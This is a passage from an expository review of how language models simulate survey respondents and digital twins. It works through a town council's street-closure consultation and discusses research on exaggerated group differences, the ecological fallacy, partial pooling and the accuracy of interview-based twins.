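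The wording of a trait may explain some of this unevenness. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the models relied on the trait closest in meaning to the question. For GPT-5-mini, a persona's belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in support for reducing income differences. Among real people it accounted for 14%, and their country mattered more. When the researchers removed the leading trait, the second-ranked trait became the leading one on 13 of the 15 questions. The list of values always came just before the question, which may have given it extra weight.

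A trait can also push answers in the wrong direction. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared simulated and real adults in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, real adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those aged 65 and over by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Mistral Small 4 simulated the older group as lonelier by 0.9 to 1.4 points in every country except Sweden, where it showed almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Terra reversed the real gap in Italy and Poland and shrank it in France and Sweden. The models apparently reproduced the stereotype of the lonely pensioner. The variance between groups can't reveal this error, because squaring a difference removes its direction.

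Even the order of the traits can affect the model's answers. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. On 13 of the 30 issues, the highest and lowest levels of support were at least 10 points apart. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. These gaps are between the most extreme of the 100 runs. The standard deviation was usually about 2 points, and some of that variation would probably appear even if the order stayed the same.

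Chen and colleagues found that reversing the answer options changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers on the American questions, and writing the persona as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9%. Repeating the identical prompt changed only 1% to 3%.

### People with uncommon combinations of traits

Shor and colleagues conclude that models can't simulate people whom surveys rarely reach, such as Black Republicans. GPT-3.5 identified the majority view of Black Republicans on only 50% of the questions, compared with 80% for all Republicans. A silicon sample seems most useful for these people, because one of Pew's large surveys contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, while a model can simulate a thousand in minutes.

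The study's own figures make the conclusion less certain. GPT-3.5's average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 30 for Republicans as a whole, so it was no worse on the rarer group. It is also easy to miss the majority view when a group is nearly evenly split, and the survey included only 121 Black Republicans from whom to determine that view.

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* tested eight models more thoroughly on combinations of traits. In real data, the effects of two traits roughly add up. Suppose 44% of the town opposes closing the street, with opposition 36 points higher among shopkeepers and 20 points lower among cyclists. About 60% of shopkeepers who cycle would then oppose it. A model that uses only one of the traits would estimate 80% or 24%.

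The researchers worked out which traits a model had used from its errors. A model makes characteristic errors when simulating Black people and different ones when simulating Republicans. If it used both traits to simulate a Black Republican, its errors should resemble the two sets combined. In 75% to 81% of cases, they looked more like the errors for one trait alone. These figures need a baseline because chance favours a single-trait match in this comparison. GPT-4o-mini's figure was 78%, compared with about 40% for a model that combined traits perfectly and about 84% for one that always dropped a trait.

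Telling models to consider both identities, or to reason step by step, didn't fix this. The models kept the more important trait in only 53% to 58% of cases, compared with about 51% for random choice, and they tended to drop race and religion. The failure was as common for typical combinations of traits as for rare ones. A White Republican persona is therefore no safer than a Black Republican one, though a council is more likely to have real data to check the White Republican persona against.

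### How a persona prompt commits the ecological fallacy

In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that a pattern among groups can be the reverse of the pattern among individuals. In data from the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, even though immigrants were less likely to be literate than native-born people. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

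The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. A persona prompt encourages this error because it gives the model only the person's traits. If 60% of non-drivers support closing the street, a given non-driver probably supports it. But recording "support" for all 1,500 of the town's non-drivers counts 600 opponents as supporters.

Robinson's warning also applies to correlations between opinions. Suppose non-drivers and drivers divide over higher parking charges as they do over closing the street, and the two answers are otherwise unrelated. Across the real town, the correlation between the answers is then 0.04, because driving links them only weakly. If the groups instead split 95/5 and 5/95 on both questions, the correlation is 0.81. Political scientists have long found that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and that only the politically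 engaged are consistent. The public that Bang and colleagues simulated resembled a population of ideologues, with answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real ones.

*Answering the persona, not the person* shows the fallacy most directly. The paper estimates the typical answer for people with each profile. Real people's answers correlated with that estimate at 0.44, Gemini's at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55. The models' answers correlated less with those of the actual people behind the personas, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

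It also summarises a similar result from *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026). Adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the simulation recovered almost nothing about individuals.

### When group traits are a sound guide

Traits do carry information, so ignoring them would also be a mistake. The best model in Shor and colleagues' comparison made about 35% fewer errors than always guessing the majority answer. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* found that simulated respondents could predict which new questions would divide groups and in which direction for three of the four group divisions it tested.

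But real data usually give the same information better. Chen and colleagues built a simple lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar traits. It predicted 59% of individual answers on the American questions, which no language model beat, and an ordinary statistical model reached 62%. On the international questions, the table got 39% right and the language models between 17% and 28%. A council that has local answers to a question should use those. If it has none, it can use a model, but it can't tell how much the model exaggerates the differences between groups.

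Published survey results for each group can correct part of the error. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to match real results within each party, which necessarily removes the excess gap between parties. But the correlations between answers to different questions still didn't match those in real people.

Group traits are best used to draw probabilistic conclusions about the group. *Answering the persona, not the person* accepts simulated respondents for testing questionnaires, exploring the direction of an effect and comparing broad segments, but not for studying differences within a segment. Even broad comparisons need checking, as the reversed age gap in loneliness shows. If the council's model predicts a split between drivers and non-drivers, the council could reasonably ensure that its survey includes enough of both. But if it published the 95% and 5% figures, it would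 be telling each half of the town that the other half almost unanimously disagrees with them.

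## How a few participants come to stand for everyone like them

Persona prompts exaggerate the influence of traits and use nothing that residents have told the council. The council could instead base the simulation on its 12 interviews, four from each of the town's three schools, but the model would still have only a few facts about each of the other 2,988 residents, such as age, occupation and school.

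Let's say six of the 12 support closing the high street. Three of the six went to Hill School, two to Park School and one to Mill School.

### Why prediction depends on resemblance

The 12 interviews alone don't rule out any combination of views among the other 2,988 residents. All of them could support the plan, or none. To predict what one of them thinks, a model needs a rule for deciding how similar that resident is to each of the 12 interviewees. A crude rule treats every resident as equally similar to all 12, and so gives everyone a 50% chance of supporting the plan. A finer rule gives more weight to interviewees of the same age or from the same school.

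Pollsters can avoid this assumption when they only want a total. If they pick 12 people at random from a list of all residents, the share of supporters among the 12 will, on average, match the share among all residents. But the council didn't pick its 12 at random. And even with a random sample, pollsters can't predict the view of a particular dentist who went to Hill School unless the dentist resembles someone in the sample.

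The assumption is built into how language models work, even if no one writes it down. A model converts a description of a resident into lists of numbers, and similar descriptions produce similar numbers, which tend to lead to similar answers. When developers train a model on the interviews, they adjust it until it gives the right answers for the 12 descriptions, which also changes its answers for every similar description.

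What the council records therefore affects who counts as similar. If the descriptions mention schools but not cars, the model will attribute the Hill School interviewees' answers to other former pupils of the school, even if the interviewees support the plan because they don't drive.

### Estimating a school's opinion from four people

To estimate support among everyone who went to Hill School, the council could use the 75% among the four interviewees who went there, which is based on very few people, or the 50% among all 12 interviewees, which ignores the school. Statisticians usually prefer a compromise called partial pooling, which moves a group's own figure part of the way towards the overall one. How far it moves depends on how many members of the group they have asked and how much members tend to agree.

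The within-school correlation, ρ, measures that agreement. It is 0 if two former pupils of the same school are no more likely to agree than any two residents, and 1 if everyone from a school holds the same view. It also equals the share of the variance in opinion that school explains. For a school with *n* interviewees,

weight = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

estimate = overall average + weight × (school average − overall average).

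With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the weight is 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63. Estimated support at Hill School is then 50% plus 0.63 times 25 points, or about 66%. The estimate stays at 50% for Park School and is 34% for Mill School.

So a shared school can be reasonable evidence of a shared opinion. If former pupils do agree that much, 66% is a better estimate than 50%. It is still rough, with a standard error of about 17 points even if the council knew the town's average exactly.

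The trouble starts when a model turns the estimate into individual answers. Support is the likeliest view for each former pupil of Hill School, so a model that always voices the likeliest view makes every one of them a supporter. If 600 residents went there, about 205 probable opponents disappear. The same model turns everyone from Mill School into an opponent. The council would see two schools in total disagreement, though its interviews had found three supporters at one and one at the other. (This is the ecological fallacy again, with a group average that itself comes from four people.)

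A model can also use too high a correlation, and 0.3 is already high. It means that support at a typical school is about 27 points above or below the town's average. Political views explain only about 10% of the variation in Americans' answers on whether women should look after the home, and it would be odd if people's old schools explained three times as much of the variation in their opinions about a street. With a correlation of 0.1, the estimate for Hill School falls to 58%.

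Models probably overestimate the correlation. Bang and colleagues found that, in seven combinations of model and survey, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in real ones. If a model exaggerated differences between schools to a similar degree, a true correlation of 0.1 could easily become 0.3 or more.

The interviews give almost no evidence of a school effect. If the six supporters had been distributed at random among the 12 interviewees, at least one school would have had three or more of them 77% of the time. A standard estimate of the within-school correlation from the 12 answers is slightly below zero, because the schools differ no more than we would expect by chance.

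Any figure like 0.3 therefore has to come from somewhere else. A statistician might take it from earlier surveys and would have to state it, so that others could dispute it. In a language model, it is implicit in billions of numbers, and a council officer who reads the simulated answers cannot see it.

### Why twelve people can be worth six

Agreement within schools also affects how much the interviews reveal about the town as a whole. If everyone from a school held the same view, the council would learn only three opinions by asking 12 people, because the other nine interviewees would just repeat them. Weaker agreement means partial repetition. The effective sample size is the number of independent respondents who would give as much information:

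effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the number of interviewees and *m* is the number from each school. With 12 interviewees, four per school and a correlation of 0.3, this is 12/1.9, or about 6.3. By the simple formula, the margin of error rises from 28 points to 39.

| Within-school correlation | Estimated support at Hill School | Independent people the 12 are worth |
|---|---|---|
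| 0 | 50% | 12 |
| 0.04 | 54% | 10.7 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 6.3 |
| 1 | 75% | 3 |

A higher correlation makes the four interviewees a better guide to their school but the 12 a worse guide to the town. Anyone who relies on the correlation to generalize about the school must also accept weaker evidence about the town. A model fails to do this if it extends the Hill School answers to all former pupils and then presents the town's total as if many independent people had contributed to it.

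The formula treats the three schools as a sample from many, which makes sense if a lot of residents grew up elsewhere. It would be wrong if everyone in town had gone to one of the three, in equal numbers. The interviews would then cover every group in the right proportion, and agreement within schools would make the 12 interviews as informative as interviews with about 17 independent people (12/0.7). So the council needs to find out how many residents went to none of these schools. Its model has no interviews with newcomers and can only represent them as blends of former pupils.

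If there are many newcomers, more interviews at the same three schools add little information. With a correlation of 0.3, interviewing every former pupil of all three would give no more information than interviewing 10 independent people (3/0.3). Interviewing 12 people from 12 different schools would give more.

Simulating all 3,000 residents adds no information either, because the model generates the other 2,988 answers from the same 12 interviews and what it learned in training.

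### What the recruits have in common

Both formulas assume that the four interviewees were chosen at random from their school's former pupils, but councils often find participants in easier ways. A retired Hill School teacher might suggest four people who are still in touch because they belong to the same cycling club. Three of them want the street closed because they cycle. The model's records show only that they went to Hill School, so the model attributes a cyclists' opinion to everyone who went there.

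Partial pooling doesn't correct this, because it allows only for chance differences between randomly chosen pupils. More interviews of the same kind make the error worse. If the council interviewed another 40 members of the club and three-quarters of them supported closure, the formula would put a weight of 0.95 on the school's own figure and estimate 74% support. The estimate would look much more precise, even though the council still hadn't interviewed any former pupils who don't cycle.

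Recruits who know each other also agree more than former pupils of their school do in general. The correlation might be 0.6 among friends recruited from the same school, but only 0.05 among all its former pupils. The 12 recruits would then provide about as much information as 4.3 independent people. A model that attributed the friends' agreement to their school would estimate 71% support at Hill School, when the true school correlation justifies at most 54%. The council can't tell from four answers which explanation is right, so it has to know how it found the people.

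### How far similar people agree

Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to associate with each other homophily. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook reviewed decades of research on it in *Birds of a Feather* (2001) and found it in marriages, friendships and working relationships. In the United States, race and ethnicity divided people's networks most, followed roughly in order by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. Some of this is choice, but neighbourhoods, families and organisations such as schools also bring similar people together.

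This gives the assumption some support. People who share surroundings also share local problems and sources of news, and they influence each other. But homophily concerns people who have some connection, and two residents who went to Hill School forty years apart may never have met. It is a better reason to expect agreement among friends from the cycling club than among everyone who went to the school.

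The research on homophily also doesn't give a number for the formula. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured something closer to it. They took ten datasets of people's judgements about texts, such as how toxic a tweet was or how polite an email was, and estimated how much of the variation came from the text and how much from traits of the person judging it. The traits always included basic demographics, and in some datasets also attitudes or behaviour.

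Traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variance. That total includes differences between the texts, since some tweets are nastier than others. Without those differences, traits explain between about 1% and 15% of the disagreement among people judging the same text. Correlations of that size would put support at Hill School between 51% and 60%, not at 66%.

Hu and Collier used a simple linear regression, which ignores how traits can combine, so richer models might explain somewhat more of the variance. But about a quarter to 70% of the variance came from neither the text nor any recorded trait. Personal experience, unrecorded beliefs and carelessness probably each account for some of it.

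For comparison, Hu and Collier looked at votes in the 2012 US presidential election, where traits explained 72% of the variance. The profiles included political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, and an American who identifies strongly with a party usually votes for it. They suggest that polarisation has made votes more predictable, whereas judging how hateful a tweet is leaves more room for personal interpretation.

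Closing a high street to traffic falls between the two. It could become a party issue, especially if a national politician took it up. Otherwise, a resident's view may depend on details that no demographic profile contains, such as a weekly hospital appointment or an elderly parent who lives on the other side of the closure.

Hu and Collier then checked whether models predict individual judgements better when the prompt describes the person. The gains were modest, and some models did worse. With a description, GPT-4's predictions explained less of the variance in three of the four datasets tested, although the drops were small. On survey questions, descriptions helped more when people's traits were more closely related to their real answers, and the best model captured up to 81% of the variance that a regression on the human data could explain. Models can evidently use relevant traits, but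 describing a person can't improve predictions much when their traits have little to do with their answers.

Training doesn't seem to change this. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned models to predict how individuals would rate texts, and adding each person's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions. Training on a person's own earlier ratings helped considerably more, but the council has no comparable data for the 2,988 people it never interviewed. The study used only these four traits because they were the only ones all its datasets shared, so other traits might have helped more.

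### Specialists who agree too much

Models also exaggerate agreement among philosophers who share a specialism. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, simulated 277 real philosophers. They gave seven models each philosopher's specialisms, interests, and the place and year of their doctorate. The models then answered 100 questions from the PhilPapers Survey, a large survey of professional philosophers, on subjects such as free will, God and capital punishment. The models tended to treat a field of specialisation as a school of thought, although its members may disagree about everything in it.

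The strongest correlation between a background trait and a view was 0.57 among the 277 real philosophers and 0.29 in the full 2020 survey of 1,785. In GPT-5.1's answers, it was 0.93. Almost every specialist in the philosophy of biology that the model simulated held that a person's identity over time is a biological matter. Neither human dataset showed a significant link between that specialty and that view.

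A philosopher's field is sometimes a good guide to their views. In the full survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, 61 percentage points more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this strong link between field and belief. A council that banned its model from using group traits would lose real patterns like this one.

Ancient philosophy is a more typical case, in which the models greatly exaggerated a real tendency. In the full survey, specialists in the field were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the simulations, the gap averaged 69 points.

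Shi and Haupt set the temperature to 0, so the models always gave the most probable answer. Choosing answers this way also makes every former pupil of Hill School a supporter. It probably explains part of the exaggeration, so the figures might be lower with random sampling. The human data are also limited, because the real philosophers left 81% of the questions unanswered and some specialisms had fewer than five of the 277 philosophers. The larger survey is therefore the better check.

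Models were worst at predicting philosophers' views on immortality, arguments for God's existence, politics and true contradictions. Except for the last, these views depend heavily on personal conviction, which a philosopher's specialism does little to determine. The models did best where philosophers largely agree, such as on whether other minds exist. Models are therefore least able to fill in for unseen people when those people disagree for personal reasons, which are the disagreements a consultation is meant to discover.

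Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 examples from 226 philosophers, each pairing a philosopher's real position with its opposite. Training brought the overall pattern of correlations between questions closer to that of real philosophers. But the average variance of the answers to a question fell from 0.042 to 0.028, further below the 0.062 among real philosophers, and on 15 questions the model gave every philosopher the same answer. Training a model on real people's opinions therefore doesn't guarantee that its answers for other people will vary realistically.

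### What a small pilot adds

Researchers often try out a survey on a small pilot group before paying for the full one. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested whether a model could reconstruct the full survey from the pilot. They used the answers of 1,466 South Koreans who had judged 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 in May 2020. They drew 74 people at random as the pilot and had models predict the other 1,392 people's answers from their demographics, thinking styles and exposure to news.

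The main outcome was discernment, the difference between a person's average ratings of the true and the false claims. Choi and colleagues checked how well the simulated data reproduced the correlations between discernment and 12 traits. A score of 1 means every correlation matches in direction and size. Their best method, which scored 0.85, was to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the pilot and make it choose among the permitted answers instead of writing text.

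On this measure, most of the model's success seems to have come from associations it had already learned between such traits and belief in false claims, and little from the 74 participants. A model that was given none of the pilot answers, and judged one claim at a time, scored 0.80, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. Adding five people from the pilot to that model's prompt lowered the score to 0.61.

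Training on the pilot data brought the simulated distribution of discernment across the population closer to the real one, cutting the distance between them from 0.48 to 0.17. Matching particular people was harder, and even the best method explained only about 14% of the differences in discernment between individuals.

The overall score also hid large differences between groups. It fell from 0.85 to 0.40 among the 215 conservatives and to 0.69 among people aged 55 to 69. If the pilot had the same political mix as everyone else, it contained about 11 conservatives, roughly as many people as the council interviewed. The figure for conservatives is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.65, and the experiment used only one pilot and one training run. The result is still a reason not to judge a model by its overall score, because a group with few members in the pilot contributes little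 to the model's training or to the test.

Choi and colleagues also tried using the pilot to correct the simulations. They took the average answer in the pilot and adjusted it by the model's estimate of how much the rest of the population would differ from the pilot participants. The real average rating of false claims was 2.04 on a four-point scale. The four prompted simulations put it between 1.77 and 2.06 before correction, and at 2.11 or 2.12 afterwards.

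The corrected estimates agree because they all rely on the same 74 people, who seem by chance to have been slightly more credulous than the rest. For the false claims, the correction greatly improved the worst simulation but made the other three slightly worse. With a pilot of 12 cyclists, the same correction would pull every simulation towards those 12 people's views.

### When a model improves on a small sample

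Running a model more times adds no information, but the model's earlier training can. The clearest example is in Gudiño-Rosero's dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which used data from a website where 267 Brazilian volunteers compared policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. Volunteers chose between two proposals at a time, making 8,719 choices in all.

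Gudiño-Rosero tried to reproduce how often all 267 volunteers had preferred each proposal. The choices of a random 5% of them, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation between proposals. Gudiño-Rosero then fine-tuned models on data from those people and used the models to predict the choices of some of the other volunteers from their demographics. Adding these predictions raised the figure to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 points.

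That is a large improvement from only 13 people's answers, and it shows that simulated answers can be useful. But changing which demographic facts the models received made little difference, so they probably didn't achieve it by working out who resembles whom. Thirteen people together make about 430 choices, so each proposal's score rested on only about 13 comparisons and was very noisy. A model can reduce that noise because it can roughly predict from a proposal's text whether people will tend to like it.

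The council would benefit less, because internet text covers renewable energy and pharmacy subsidies at length but contains little about one town's high street. The volunteers were also the whole population the study tried to reproduce, so its results don't show how well the method would describe Brazilians who never visited the website.

In the same experiment, Gudiño-Rosero trained six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, on half the volunteers and tested them on the other half. Llama 2 was the most accurate, predicting 77% of individual choices correctly. Three others predicted about 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

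All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. Three were also slightly more accurate for younger people than for older ones. Accuracy did not differ consistently between men and women.

Gudiño-Rosero balanced the groups before comparing them, so a shortage of conservatives in the training data doesn't explain these gaps. The models' pre-training might be responsible, since their default opinions also tend to resemble those of liberal and educated people. Or the liberal volunteers might have been easier to predict. They chose Lula's proposals over others 71% of the time, so even a simple rule based on their politics did well. The models are several generations old, and newer ones might have smaller gaps.

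Unequal accuracy matters more when a model is used to represent people who never took part. If it predicts graduates better than non-graduates, most of its errors will be about non-graduates, who may also be less likely to answer a council's invitation to an interview. Recruiting the same number of participants from each group doesn't ensure that the model learns equally well from each.

### How many respondents a model is worth

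Researchers can also express a model's prior knowledge as a number of people. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) start from earlier questions that real people have answered. For each question, they simulate some answers with a model, calculate a confidence interval from those answers, and widen the interval by a fixed factor.

An interval estimated from a few simulated answers is wide and usually includes the real result. As more answers are added, it narrows around the model's average and stops including the real result. In one illustration, 40% of real people say yes, but the model's long-run figure is 60%. The interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and it no longer includes 40% with 18 or more.

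Huang and colleagues look for the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still include the real result for nearly all the questions. They divide that number by the widening factor and treat the result as the number of real respondents hidden inside the model. They compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person concealed inside.

On 385 questions about American public opinion, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as a random sample of 58 people, the highest number among the eight models tested. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points on a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 mini, the newest model, did worse than GPT-4o on these questions. When the task was to predict how many school pupils would answer a maths question correctly, every model was equivalent to a sample of about 20 people or fewer.

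This number and the council's 6.3 measure different problems. The 12 interviewees count as only about six people because they partly repeat each other. GPT-4o counts as only 58, however many answers it produces, because its long-run average is wrong by varying amounts. The intervals have to be right on nearly every question, so the 58 mostly reflects the questions on which the model does worst. The model may do better on a typical question.

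The number also applies only to the same population and to questions similar to the ones used to calculate it, so GPT-4o's figure of 58 Americans can't be added to the council's 12 residents to make 70. To find out how many residents its own model could stand in for, the council would need real answers from residents to many earlier questions.

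## Whether modelling individuals avoids the problem

Telling a model what kind of person to be can make its answers less accurate than ignoring groups would. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, had three leading models answer as groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment, and compared the answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models would have been more accurate if they had given every group the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

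The proposed solution is to replace demographic categories with data about each person. If a shopkeeper told an interviewer she wants more space for tables outside her shop, her digital twin can support the closure even if most shopkeepers oppose it. The council could interview every resident once and ask their twins any later questions.

### What counts as getting people right

Suppose 100 residents vote on the closure, 60 for and 40 against, and the council has three simulations of the vote. In the first, everyone votes for the closure. The second picks 60 residents at random as supporters. The third uses a simulated twin of each resident, and it gets 88 votes right but records 12 supporters as opponents.

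| Simulation | Residents predicted correctly | Simulated vote | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes for | 60% | 100 to 0 | Yes |
| Random 60 vote for | about 52% | 60 to 40 | Yes |
| Twins | 88% | 48 to 52 | No |

The twins predict a particular resident's vote far better than the other simulations do, but only they get the decision wrong. The random simulation reproduces the distribution exactly but contains no information about any individual resident.

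Predicting a person's answers, reproducing a population's distribution of answers and producing the same collective outcome are therefore separate standards, and a model that meets one may not meet another. The best-known figures for digital twins are for how well they predict individuals' answers, but a council that wants to know what the town thinks needs the distribution to be right.

### A thousand two-hour interviews

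*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tests modelling individuals as a remedy, using data from 1,052 American adults. The latest version, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, following an existing script about life history, family, work and society and adding its own follow-up questions. The average transcript is about 6,500 words long.

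The participants then completed the core of the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the repeat shows how much of a simulation's error might come from the participants' own inconsistency.

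The researchers simulated each person in five ways, using demographics, a short paragraph the person had written, survey answers, the interview, or the survey answers and interview together. They kept the answer to each target question out of the prompt and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. These are the results for the General Social Survey.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
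|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics beat always choosing the most common answer by about one percentage point, and those based on the combined personal data beat it by more than 13. The larger gain came without training the model on other participants' answers to the same questions. When the researchers trained a smaller open model on such answers, it reached 75.2% accuracy with the personal data but only 62.2% with demographics.

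Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers when asked again. For the best simulation here, this gives about 92%. An earlier version of the study reported 85%, which is easy to misread as the share of answers the simulation got right. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% by the same calculation.

People's own consistency isn't a strict limit on how accurately a simulation can predict their answers. Someone who would say yes to a question 80% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time, but a program that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. A simulation at 92% may therefore have more room to improve than the figure suggests.

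The interviews directly answered about one survey question in ten, and contained information from which the model could infer the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. For the remaining questions, the model presumably relied on what similar people tend to think, much as partial pooling does when there is little data on a group.

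Much of the benefit remained after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, with accuracy falling only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% when they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, so the model was mostly using what people had said rather than their way of talking.

Personal data didn't help with the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. No prompted simulation predicted their choices more closely than the sample average did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people profess but not how they act under material incentives. The council should be similarly careful when a twin's answers indicate that a resident would shop on foot once the cars have gone.

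### What the personal data repaired

The same simulations can be checked for flattening and over-determination. The first two columns of figures below are for the simulations, and the last is for the participants.

| Measure | Demographics | Survey and interview | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to the real spread | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
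| Average strength of correlation between answers and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Typical size of an experiment's effect, relative to the real effect | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Each error shrank by about half but remained substantial. Based on the squared correlations, ideology explained roughly 32% of the variance with demographics, 14% with personal data and 7% among the participants, so even with personal data it counted for about twice as much as it should. A researcher who used the simulated experiments to plan a real one would still expect effects nearly five times too large and so recruit far too few people.

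Park and colleagues also tested whether each simulation resembled the person it modelled more than a generic simulation given no information about anyone. Simulations given only demographics matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. Those given the survey and interview matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the personal data made the simulations more like the people they modelled, not just more varied.

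The gaps in accuracy between groups mostly narrowed. The gap between the best and worst predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 percentage points with demographics to 5.2 with the combined data. The gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points, and the gap by income from 3.7 to 2.6. Even a fair simulation would likely show some gap, because some groups answer less consistently than others. Participants' own consistency also differed by 5.2 points across ideological groups.

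Interviews alone did less to narrow the gaps between groups. They made no clear difference to the ideological gap and widened the racial gap by 1.8 points, while the combined data widened the gap by religious attendance from 2.7 to 3.9. Even very good interviews can't help with people who are never interviewed, and only 2.3% of the participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%.

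Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards. The interviews remain private, which protects the participants but makes it harder for outsiders to check how closely the transcripts match the test questions.

Participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, paying 3,000 residents would cost the council $180,000. The council could ask them about the high street during the interviews, so the expense makes sense only if it plans to put many later questions to the twins.

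### Twins built from 500 answers

A large study led from Columbia University, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), was much less encouraging. The researchers worked with people who had already spent an average of nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They created a digital twin of each person by putting that person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1. They then recruited 1,784 of these people for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes.

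Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale's range and scores 0.833. The researchers also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher ratings had twins who also gave higher ratings.

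| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers, including those 14 | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, since a difference of 0.002 is well within chance. The answers did improve the correlation, though it remained weak.

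One measure can improve without the other. Suppose two shopkeepers of the same age and background rate the closure 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations based on demographics give both a 3, so each is off by one point. The full twins answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each, but they correctly show which shopkeeper likes the closure more. Twins like these could help the council decide whom to invite to a meeting of likely supporters, but they couldn't show how much support there is.

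The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so the extra data didn't remove the unequal accuracy found in simpler simulations.

Peng and colleagues also argue that the twins' answers are stereotyped. Those answers differed from the demographics-only versions' answers by an average of 0.132 of the scale, and from the actual people's answers by 0.252. Some of the difference between these distances is unavoidable, because both simulations come from the same model and share 14 facts, whereas people's answers also contain changes of mind and careless clicks. The lack of any gain in accuracy is stronger evidence that the twins made little use of the personal data.

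Other errors were unrelated to demographics. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly where people got them wrong, and their answers expressed more comfort with hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. They also showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. The model had probably learned the published result. A twin that reproduces famous experiments may therefore do worse on a question nobody has studied, such as the closure of one town's high street.

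The twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. According to Peng and colleagues, this makes it roughly as good an estimate as the average of ten randomly chosen people. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise the correlation above 0.232.

### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is probably how closely the personal data related to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted people's social and political attitudes from interviews about their lives and society and from their answers to the rest of the same survey. Someone's view on welfare spending is a good guide to their view on health spending. Peng and colleagues had to predict reactions to new situations from personality and reasoning tests, which may be of very little use for predicting whether a person minds an algorithm reading their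 job application.

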